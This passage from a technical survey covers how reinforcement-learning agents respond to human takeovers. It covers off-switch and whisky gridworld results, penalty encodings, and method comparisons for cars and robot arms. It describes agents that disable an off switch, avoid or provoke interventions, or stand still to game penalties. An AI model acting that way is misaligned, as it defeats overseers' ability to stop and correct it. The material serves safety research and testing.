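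| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one world right and the other wrong. In both worlds, something replaces the agent's chosen actions later on, and an algorithm either includes those replacements in its values or leaves them out. Q-learning leaves them out. It values the interruption cell as if the agent will walk straight on, so going to the button only adds steps. It values the whisky as if the agent will walk straight to the goal afterwards, so the 5 points seem to have no drawback. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy account for the replacements in both worlds, so they press the button and leave the whisky.

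Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because Langlois and Everitt class it as on-policy but it behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. A better predictor is whether the backup uses an action the agent would choose or the action the machine executed.

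Training was less stable than the table suggests. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between using the button and ignoring it, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They had also shrunk the whisky world, and because ordinary random steps do less harm on a small grid, they made the random actions lead away from the goal.

With Q-learning, an engineer can get the desired behavior in both worlds by choosing which action the log records. After the agent drinks the whisky, the log has to store the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it. The randomness then appears to be a property of the world, like a slippery floor, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. In the off-switch world, the log has to store the executed action. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code to do this.

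*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that prevent unsafe actions, describes both ways of logging and a third, which stores both actions and penalizes the proposed one. For the car, storing only the proposed action without a penalty would be dangerous. The entry for step 48 would pair (0.2, 0.5) with a next state in which the car is braking and turning back into its lane. Q-learning would then learn that accelerating towards a parked van is a safe way to return to the lane.

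### How a penalty brings the planning back

Whether Q-learning is indifferent to overrides depends on the reward. Langlois and Everitt showed that Q-learning finds the best policy for the logged rewards, as if nobody would override its actions. If those rewards include a penalty for takeovers, the best policy avoids takeovers. They don't work through this case, so the following example is derived from their equations.

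A delivery car can be in three places, and the discount factor is 0.9:

- **Fork:** The car can take a detour, which ends the drive with a delivery worth 0.6, or a short road to the approach, which has no immediate reward.
- **Approach:** The car can only drive on to the school, again with no reward.
- **School:** Driving on ends the drive with a delivery worth 1, and stopping ends it with 0. On half of the visits, the person takes over and stops the car for a reason that its sensors can't detect.

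Without a penalty, Q-learning values the school at 1, the value of the best action there. The approach is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the short road is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is more than the detour's 0.6, so the car takes the short road however often the person stops it. Empirical Sarsa values the school at 0.5, the average over what happened there. The short road is then worth only 0.405, so the car takes the detour.

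The engineer adds RLIF's penalty of −1 on the last step before a takeover, which here is the drive from the approach to the school. Half of these drives lead to a takeover, so their average reward is −0.5. With Q-learning, the approach is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 and the short road 0.36, so the car now takes the detour.

| Update rule and penalty | School | Approach | Short road | Detour | Choice at the fork |
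|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | Short road |
| Empirical Sarsa, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.6 | Detour |
| Q-learning, −1 on the step before the takeover | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | Detour |
| Q-learning, −1 on the person's first step | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | Short road |

Virtual Sarsa gives the same results as Q-learning once its policy has learned to choose the best action. Any penalty above about 0.47 changes the route. If there is no reward for deliveries, as in RLIF, any penalty changes the route, because the detour is worth 0 and the short road is worth less than 0.

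As in the running example, backups carry the penalty to the earlier choice. Pronovost and colleagues show more generally that avoiding takeovers can rule out an action that never directly triggers one, if the action leads to states where a takeover is unavoidable.

The penalty creates a state incentive but, in this example, no policy incentive. The car has learned only to avoid the school, where the person stops it. At the school, it would still propose to drive past, because driving on is still worth 1 and stopping 0.

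Moving the penalty by one step, to the person's first step, removes the effect, as the last row of the table shows. The penalty lowers the value of stopping at the school from 0 to −1, but Q-learning's backup uses the value of the best action at the school, which is still driving on. The penalty therefore doesn't change the value of the approach. Wu, Huang and colleagues put their penalty on this step but also trained the policy to copy the person. If the backup uses the policy's own action and the policy has learned to stop at the school, the penalty carries back and the approach is worth −0.9.

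Whether this planning is desirable depends on why the person took over. It helps if the person took over because the car was drifting towards a van, but in the delivery example it makes the car give up the better road to avoid stops that weren't its fault. The car that never left its starting point is a more extreme case. Leaving planned stops out of the reward won't make the car ignore them if the backup uses the executed next action.

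### Backups in current robot systems

Many robots that learn from takeovers use a backup like virtual Sarsa's. Liu and colleagues, who developed PACT, describe the standard target as the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's own next action. *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from inconsistent interventions, also draws the next action from the policy. Luo and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm for RLIF, so in theory its robots plan around takeovers only because of the penalty.

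Other systems estimate values from logged outcomes, including those of steps a person controlled. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, first trains its value function to predict the total reward that followed each state, which gives the average result across everyone who contributed to the data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoids for shops, fits its value function to autonomous runs, demonstrations and corrections together. These values resemble empirical Sarsa's, so they can include credit for human rescues.

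*ROVE* counters this with a large penalty. An operator who takes over a humanoid often hesitates or pulls back its hands before making progress. The method assigns a reward of −500 at the end of this adjustment period, compared with −1 for an ordinary step. The penalty falls on a human-controlled step, and one-step Q-learning might never carry it back to the robot's earlier steps. *ROVE*'s training targets can do so because they follow the logged rewards without discounting.

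Multi-step backups fall in between. For fine-tuning, *ROVE* adds up the logged rewards over a fixed number of steps, then adds an estimate of future reward. Leike and colleagues avoided such backups for Rainbow because it quickly learns to avoid the whisky with three-step backups. In the delivery example, a three-step backup from the fork includes what happened at the school. The short road's value is then 0.405, so the car takes the detour even without a penalty. Lengthening the backup to speed up learning may therefore also change how the agent responds to takeovers.

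### Where the theory stops applying

The proofs cover tabular learning, in which the computer stores a separate Q-value for every action in every state. They also require the agent to try each of these actions repeatedly during training. Real takeovers tend to violate this condition, because a careful person steps in every time the car is about to crash.

Suppose the person in the delivery example stops the car on every visit to the school. The log then has no data on what happens when the car drives on, so Q-learning keeps its initial estimate of that action's value. If the estimate is 0, the short road is also worth 0 and the car takes the detour, even without a penalty. If it is 1, the car takes the short road. In theory, the car should be indifferent to takeovers, but here its route depends on an arbitrary initial estimate.

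A neural network fills such gaps by generalizing from similar situations, and its estimates are often too high. *GAINS* reports that robots kept returning to bad states even after repeated human corrections. It links this to inflated Q-values and lists several causes, including the mismatch between people's actions and the policy's, and the small amount of new data for each training update. A robot can therefore keep making a mistake that leads to takeovers even though its backup gives it no incentive to do so.

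A penalty adds another complication, because the person's reasons for taking over change as the agent improves. An approach that led to a takeover in the first hour may be harmless in the third, when the agent can handle what comes next. But the old −1 stays in the log, and the convergence proofs assume that an action's average reward in a given state doesn't change.

The theory also leaves out some common algorithms. Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure whether methods that adjust the policy directly would be easy to make safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, REINFORCE, on another toy problem and found it behaved differently from their other four algorithms. They left an explanation to future work.

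Even an agent with no incentive to avoid takeovers can perform worse after one. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policy needs a memory because its sensors give an incomplete picture of the traffic. During an override, the memory keeps updating while another controller flies the drone. The collision risk was higher after the policy regained control, partly because its memory contained less usable information about the situation. The best of three memories redesigned to account for the interruption reduced collisions after an override by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse.

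## Comparing the encodings, choosing one and testing the result

Researchers have compared many of these methods directly, and the results conflict. In one experiment the penalty beat the label by 103 points to 12, but in another the agent trained with the penalty failed to learn the task. HACO, the driving method that combines a preference with a takeover cost, succeeded in 83%, 14% and 11% of test drives in three papers. The results depend heavily on who supervised, when they stepped in and how long the agent trained.

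### The penalty against the label

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF, their penalty method, with HG-DAgger, which copies the person's actions on the steps the person controls and ignores the other steps. They used programs as supervisors, so they could choose how well each one did the task and when it stepped in. A reference expert scores 100.

| Task, and the supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers at bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, takeovers when actions differ | HG-DAgger, random takeovers (85% chance per step) |
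|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walking, about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |
| Rotating a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Rotating a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |

RLIF did far better than HG-DAgger when the supervisor was bad at the task but stepped in at the right moments. With random takeovers, RLIF had almost no advantage in the walking task but still did much better in the hopping task, though its results there varied a lot between runs. HG-DAgger did slightly better in one case, where a highly skilled supervisor controlled most of the steps.

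The comparison gives RLIF an advantage, because its supervisor had access to knowledge about the task that HG-DAgger's lacked. RLIF's supervisor decided when to step in by using a separate value function, which could be much better than the supervisor's own walking. HG-DAgger's supervisor stepped in when its own action differed from the robot's by more than a threshold, so a supervisor that walked badly also chose badly when to step in. People may well be better at judging driving than at driving, but this experiment assumes that rather than testing it.

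Teegavarapu and colleagues found the opposite order with real people. Four participants each supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, for a total of 48 training runs. Runs lasted 8,000 steps for the cube and 12,000 for the can. RLIF failed to learn in that many steps, and so did HIL-SERL, which learns from takeovers and a task reward. HG-DAgger learned part of the task, and the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, did best.

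The small budget can't fully explain RLIF's failure, because the real arm in the RLIF experiments learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes, which is at most 12,000 steps at ten commands a second. But its attempts lasted no more than 50 steps, while one of the tasks in the newer study takes about 400, so there was more to learn. A single expert user also supervised the arm, and may have timed takeovers better than the four participants did.

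HIL-SERL also has a problem with long tasks, because its reward comes only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 400 steps away keeps only 2% of its value. HIL-SERL does learn when it has more time. It averaged 84% on five real tasks in the *UniIntervene++* experiments, which had budgets of roughly 18,000 to 82,000 steps. The study with four people therefore shows that RLIF and HIL-SERL learned too slowly for that study's budget, not that they would never have learned.

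The two studies agree about labels. In a separate simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of the corrections by using supervisors that ranged from succeeding about half the time to perfect. With perfect supervisors, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors.

### Why HACO scored 83%, 14% and 11%

Three papers tested overlapping sets of methods in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The table gives the share of test drives in which the car reached its destination without help.

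| Method | How it uses takeovers | Li and colleagues: steering wheel, 30,000–50,000 steps | Peng and colleagues: keyboard, 40,000–51,000 steps | Cai and colleagues: gamepad, 10,000 steps | Cai and colleagues: program as supervisor, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Preference and label | – | – | 76% | 81% |
| PVP | Preference, through Q-values | – | 86% | 46% | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Label; the car asks for help | – | – | 45% | 49% |
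| EnsembleDAgger | Label; the car asks for help | – | – | 36% | 41% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Label, with extra weight on corrections | 64% | 47% | 23% | 33% |
| HACO | Preference and penalty | 83% | 14% | 11% | 36% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Constraint | – | – | 1% | 11% |
| HG-DAgger | Label | 4% | 5% | – | – |

Peng and colleagues probably set HACO up properly for their comparison, because they used its published code and because Peng and Zhou co-wrote all three papers.

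Training time explains part of the difference. PVP scored 86% with 40,000 steps but 46% with 10,000. A 10,000-step test mainly measures how fast each method learns, and Cai and colleagues present PPL's advantage as greater efficiency. But HACO scored 14% after 40,000 steps, more than it had when it reached 83%.

The control device may also matter. Keys tend to produce full steering or none, and HACO's objective puts no direct upper limit on the value of a human action. Peng and colleagues found that a similar objective made the policy learn people's most extreme actions. They didn't test HACO with different devices in the same simulator, so this explanation is a guess. In a second simulator, CARLA, they used a steering wheel, and HACO succeeded in 40% of drives after 24,000 steps, compared with 73% for PVP.

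Results also depend on how the person supervises. In its developers' own tests, HACO did much worse when the person took over less often and for longer each time. The developers' 83% is an average of three runs, while the 14% appears to come from one.

Some of the differences don't come from the encoding. In CARLA, PVP's success rate fell from 73% to 33% when training no longer sampled equally from human and agent steps. It fell to 20% when the car's actions included some randomness, because people found the jittery car hard to supervise. A comparison of two encodings should keep such details the same.

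Expert Intervention Learning, the constraint method, also has very uneven results. After training with people, it succeeded in only 1% of drives. At wiping a simulated table, it succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 51% for Intervention Weighted Regression and 58% for PVP. It may have driven poorly because the supervisor acted on a forecast. If a supervisor takes over before the car has done anything wrong, the method marks good steps as bad. But the program that supervised the wiping task also used a forecast, so this can't fully explain the poor driving.

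In all of these papers, the authors' own method won the main comparison. Researchers know best how to tune their own method, and they also choose the tasks, so the results may favor it. Comparisons between two methods that other researchers invented are less exposed to this bias. Intervention Weighted Regression beat HG-DAgger in all three such comparisons: 64% to 4% and 47% to 5% in MetaDrive, and 60% to 47% in CARLA. These are mostly single runs, but they agree with each other and with the results that the inventors of Intervention Weighted Regression got on a robot arm.

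### Can a program stand in for the person?

An engineer can't ask people to supervise hundreds of training runs, so a simulated supervisor is often necessary. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether their simulated supervisors led to the same choice of algorithm as real people did. They trained the same six methods under three kinds of supervisor:

- The first tended to step in after progress had dropped over nine steps.
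- The second stepped in when the robot's current action was bad.
- The third stepped in at random, about as often as people did.

They ranked the methods by final success rate under each supervisor and compared the rankings with the one from real people. Their measure was the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a simulated supervisor swaps the third and sixth of six methods, each is off by three places, the squared differences add up to 18, and the correlation is 0.49.

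The progress-based supervisor scored 1.0, meaning it put all six methods in the same order as real people did. The other two agreed less well with people. The one that reacted to bad actions favored HG-DAgger, and the one that took over at random favored HIL-SERL.

Comparing rankings of the methods is a sensible way to test a simulated supervisor, because the engineer mainly wants to know which method to use. The progress-based rule predicts individual takeovers poorly, but it still ranked the methods correctly, even though the researchers had fitted it to the timing of takeovers and not to the ranking.

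A perfect score on six methods is less impressive than it sounds, though. Three of the six are versions of Q-OIL: the full method, one without its label term, and one without its bonus. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed with real people, so chance may have decided which of them came last. The success rates may also differ even when the ranking is correct.

The driving results allow a second test. Cai and colleagues trained seven interactive methods with real people and, separately, with a program that stepped in when it forecast a crash or when the car was too slow. The two rankings differ only in the order of HACO and Intervention Weighted Regression, so their rank correlation is 0.96. But HACO succeeded in 36% of drives when trained with the program and 11% when trained with people, so the program's result for one method can be far from the result with people even when the rankings nearly match.

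### Choosing an encoding

None of these studies trained all four encodings on the same log, so the following procedure is a proposal based on their separate results.

1. Remove takeovers that had nothing to do with how well the machine was doing, such as planned stops.
2. Review a random sample of about 50 of the rest. For each, check whether something had gone wrong shortly before the onset, and whether the person's action was better than the agent's proposal.
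3. Choose an encoding from the table below.
4. Check that some part of the objective rewards doing the task, and add a term if nothing does.
5. Train a small pilot with the two most promising options and test both without a person.

A sample of 50 corrections is enough for a rough choice. If 70% of them are good, the true share is probably between 57% and 83%.

| What the review shows | Start with | Then add |
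|---|---|---|
| Good corrections | Labels, with about half the training weight on corrections and none on the steps just before the onset | A preference term, if the software logs the agent's proposals |
| Poor corrections, informative timing | A penalty at the onset | A task reward, or a prior policy that already moves |
| Stops without a correction | A penalty, or an emergency stop that ends the episode | A task reward or prior policy, as above |
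| A known safety limit | A blocker that works at run time | A penalty for the blocked action, and no credit for what the backup controller does next |
| Poor corrections, uninformative timing | None of these | Clearer instructions for the supervisor, or demonstrations from someone else |

Labels are the natural choice for good corrections because they are simple and don't reward evasion or provocation. Published results don't give a cut-off for "good". An engineer whose review finds that about 60% of corrections are good could include both a label and a penalty in the pilot.

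A person who only presses a stop button provides no action to copy or compare, which rules out labels and preference pairs. RLIF still works because it needs only the moment of the intervention from the person, but it also needs something to keep the machine from standing still.

A safety limit needs a blocker because the other encodings only make bad actions less likely. A target for the number of takeovers can't replace the blocker, since training corrects the machine only after it has exceeded the target.

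Combining encodings helps most when each one uses a different part of the takeover. In PPL, for example, the label is used to teach what to do and the preference to teach what not to do, and the two together worked far better than either alone. Combining encodings can also do harm when the credit for human-controlled steps outweighs the penalty for causing them, so an engineer should add up both over a long takeover before using them together.

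*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) shows a useful way to test a combination of terms. Its method turns both the timing of a takeover and the correction into preferences. One set of pairs compares the correction with the robot behavior it replaced, and the other compares different moments of the robot's behavior before the takeover. The paper compares training on each set alone with training on both. An engineer can do the same with any two terms and drop one if the combination doesn't beat the better of the two alone.

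### A robot arm with a clumsy operator

Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket, and its operator notices problems early but handles the 3D mouse badly. In a review of 50 takeovers, 42 followed a stall or a slip, but the operator's action was better than the arm's proposal in only 28 of the 50.

Labels are a poor choice here because 44% of the corrections would teach the arm a worse action. The timing suits a penalty, but the study with four people suggests that learning from the penalty alone could be slow.

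If a camera can detect a finished insertion, the engineer can make success the main reward and use the corrections as hints. Two methods do this in different ways:

- Q-OIL gives human-controlled steps a small bonus that doesn't spread to earlier steps, and adds a weak label term.
- SiLRI, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the arm close to the operator's average action, but only loosely where the operator's actions vary.

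*BEE* (2026) applies an approach similar to SiLRI's to vision-language-action policies. It uses corrections to set how tightly to constrain the policy in each state, rather than treating them as actions to copy.

Neither the Q-OIL paper nor the SiLRI paper tests the other's method. SiLRI suits an operator whose mistakes are scattered, because scattered actions loosen its constraint. Q-OIL seems safer if the operator makes the same mistake every time, because its bonus and label are both small. Q-OIL also has some support from hard tasks on a real two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack pocket in 50% of trials, against 0% for the same training without the bonus. It succeeded at pouring coffee beans in 70% of trials with the bonus and 30% without, a difference of only four successes with ten trials per method.

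The engineer should train a method for long enough before giving up on it. Each of the five tasks in the *UniIntervene++* experiments took between 29 and 131 minutes of training. At ten steps a second, the 12,000 steps that were too few for RLIF and HIL-SERL amount to only 20 minutes of motion.

If there is no camera to detect success, RLIF is the better starting point. The operator should then step in when the arm stalls as well as when it slips. A few demonstrations and short attempts should help, as they probably did in the original experiments.

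In either case, it's worth training one version without the human term. If that version does equally well, the corrections aren't improving the final policy, though they may still save training time. Repeating the test with a second operator would show whether the result depends on one person's habits.

### A test car with a safety driver

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 takeovers by trained safety drivers. If they resemble the road takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, about 600 were for turns, lane changes or stops, and the engineer should leave those out. Others will reflect the driver's taste, which belongs in that driver's settings. Perhaps 150 involve a real hazard.

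These drivers are skilled, so their corrections are worth copying, but many come too late to copy unchanged. The engineer can remove the drift before each takeover from the data and move the correction earlier, as Ren and colleagues did with takeovers of real cars. A preference term can then make the plan that the driver rejected less likely.

Liu and colleagues' TakeAD method also combines labels with preferences. Their supervisor was a program, so a log from human drivers will probably be noisier than theirs.

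A penalty alone would be risky, because the easiest way to avoid 150 hazards is to drive very slowly or not at all. A blocker should enforce fixed rules, such as a minimum distance to pedestrians. The engineer should log every time the blocker acts and switch it off in simulation, to see whether the car has learned the rule.

The company also has to keep the car safe while it collects more data. Peng and colleagues prove a bound for this period:

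expected number of bad actions ≤ (κ + ε × ψ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The number on the left is discounted, so later actions count for less. κ is the share of steps on which the car takes a bad action and the driver doesn't intervene, ε is the driver's own error rate, and ψ is the intervention rate. With κ = 0.1%, ε = 1%, ψ = 12% and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.22 bad actions over roughly the next ten seconds.

If the car improves and the driver needs to control only 6% of the steps, the bound falls to 0.16. But if the driver also becomes less attentive and κ doubles to 0.2%, it rises to 0.26. A test drive can therefore become more dangerous even as the intervention rate falls. The bound also describes the car and driver together, so it doesn't apply once the car drives without the driver.

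### Checking for evasion and provocation

The studies ran some of the necessary checks, and others are proposals.

| Check | What researchers have done | What an engineer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Test without the person | All three driving papers did this on separate test roads | Short unassisted tests throughout training |
| Count failures independently of takeovers | Li, Peng and their colleagues counted crashes in the simulator | The same count for near misses on real roads |
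| Measure idling and progress | Cai and colleagues measured how much of each route the car completed | Time spent standing still on a clear road |
| Examine behavior before onsets | Teegavarapu and colleagues did so to study people, not to find provocation | Q-value comparisons, restarts and retraining, described below |

Testing without a person is the most important check, because it exposes a machine that relies on human takeovers. An engineer needs about 300 drives without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. For a real car, these tests belong in simulation or on a closed track first.

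*UniIntervene++* includes short tests during training in which the robot's policy runs unassisted for a limited number of steps. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After the policy passes several tests, the next one is longer. The results don't count towards the reward.

In the same system, people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, but people and programs together controlled 56%. An engineer should therefore count help from programs as well as from people.

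A failure count is necessary but can be misleading by itself, as the HACO experiments show.

| Version of HACO | Destination reached | Average driving reward | Safety violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | 349 | 0.79 |
| Constant takeover penalty (the car stood still) | 0% | 23 | 0.42 |
| No takeover cost (the car drove to the road's edge) | 0% | 85 | 1.07 |

The car that stood still had the fewest safety violations, so anyone comparing the cars only on safety would have chosen it over the one that could drive.

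Takeovers per hour can hide evasion in the same way. Suppose a car covers 30 kilometers in an hour with six takeovers, and after more training it covers 6 kilometers in an hour with two. Takeovers per hour have fallen by two-thirds, but takeovers per kilometer have risen from 0.20 to 0.33. The engineer should use the same routes before and after the extra training, since otherwise the car could lower its takeover rate just by driving on easier roads.

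Idling needs to be compared with human behavior too, because a car should stand still at a red light. The unassisted tests in *UniIntervene++* don't require movement where the demonstration barely moves. For a car, an engineer could count only the stops where a human driver would have kept going.

Provocation is harder to detect. One warning sign is more frequent onsets, or worse driving just before them, while the training objective keeps improving. The engineer can then compare the Q-values of different actions in states shortly before the onsets. In the running example, drifting at step 40 should have a lower value than staying in the lane. If it has a higher value, the agent has an incentive to drift, although the estimate may be wrong.

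To see whether the car corrects the drift by itself, the engineer can restart a simulation at step 40 with nobody ready to take over. If it doesn't, it depends on human takeovers, but that may be because its training never included the consequences of drifting. To test whether the car drifts because it gets credit for what happens under human control, the engineer can train a second copy on the same log without that credit. If only the first copy drifts, and this holds over several training runs, the credit is probably the cause.
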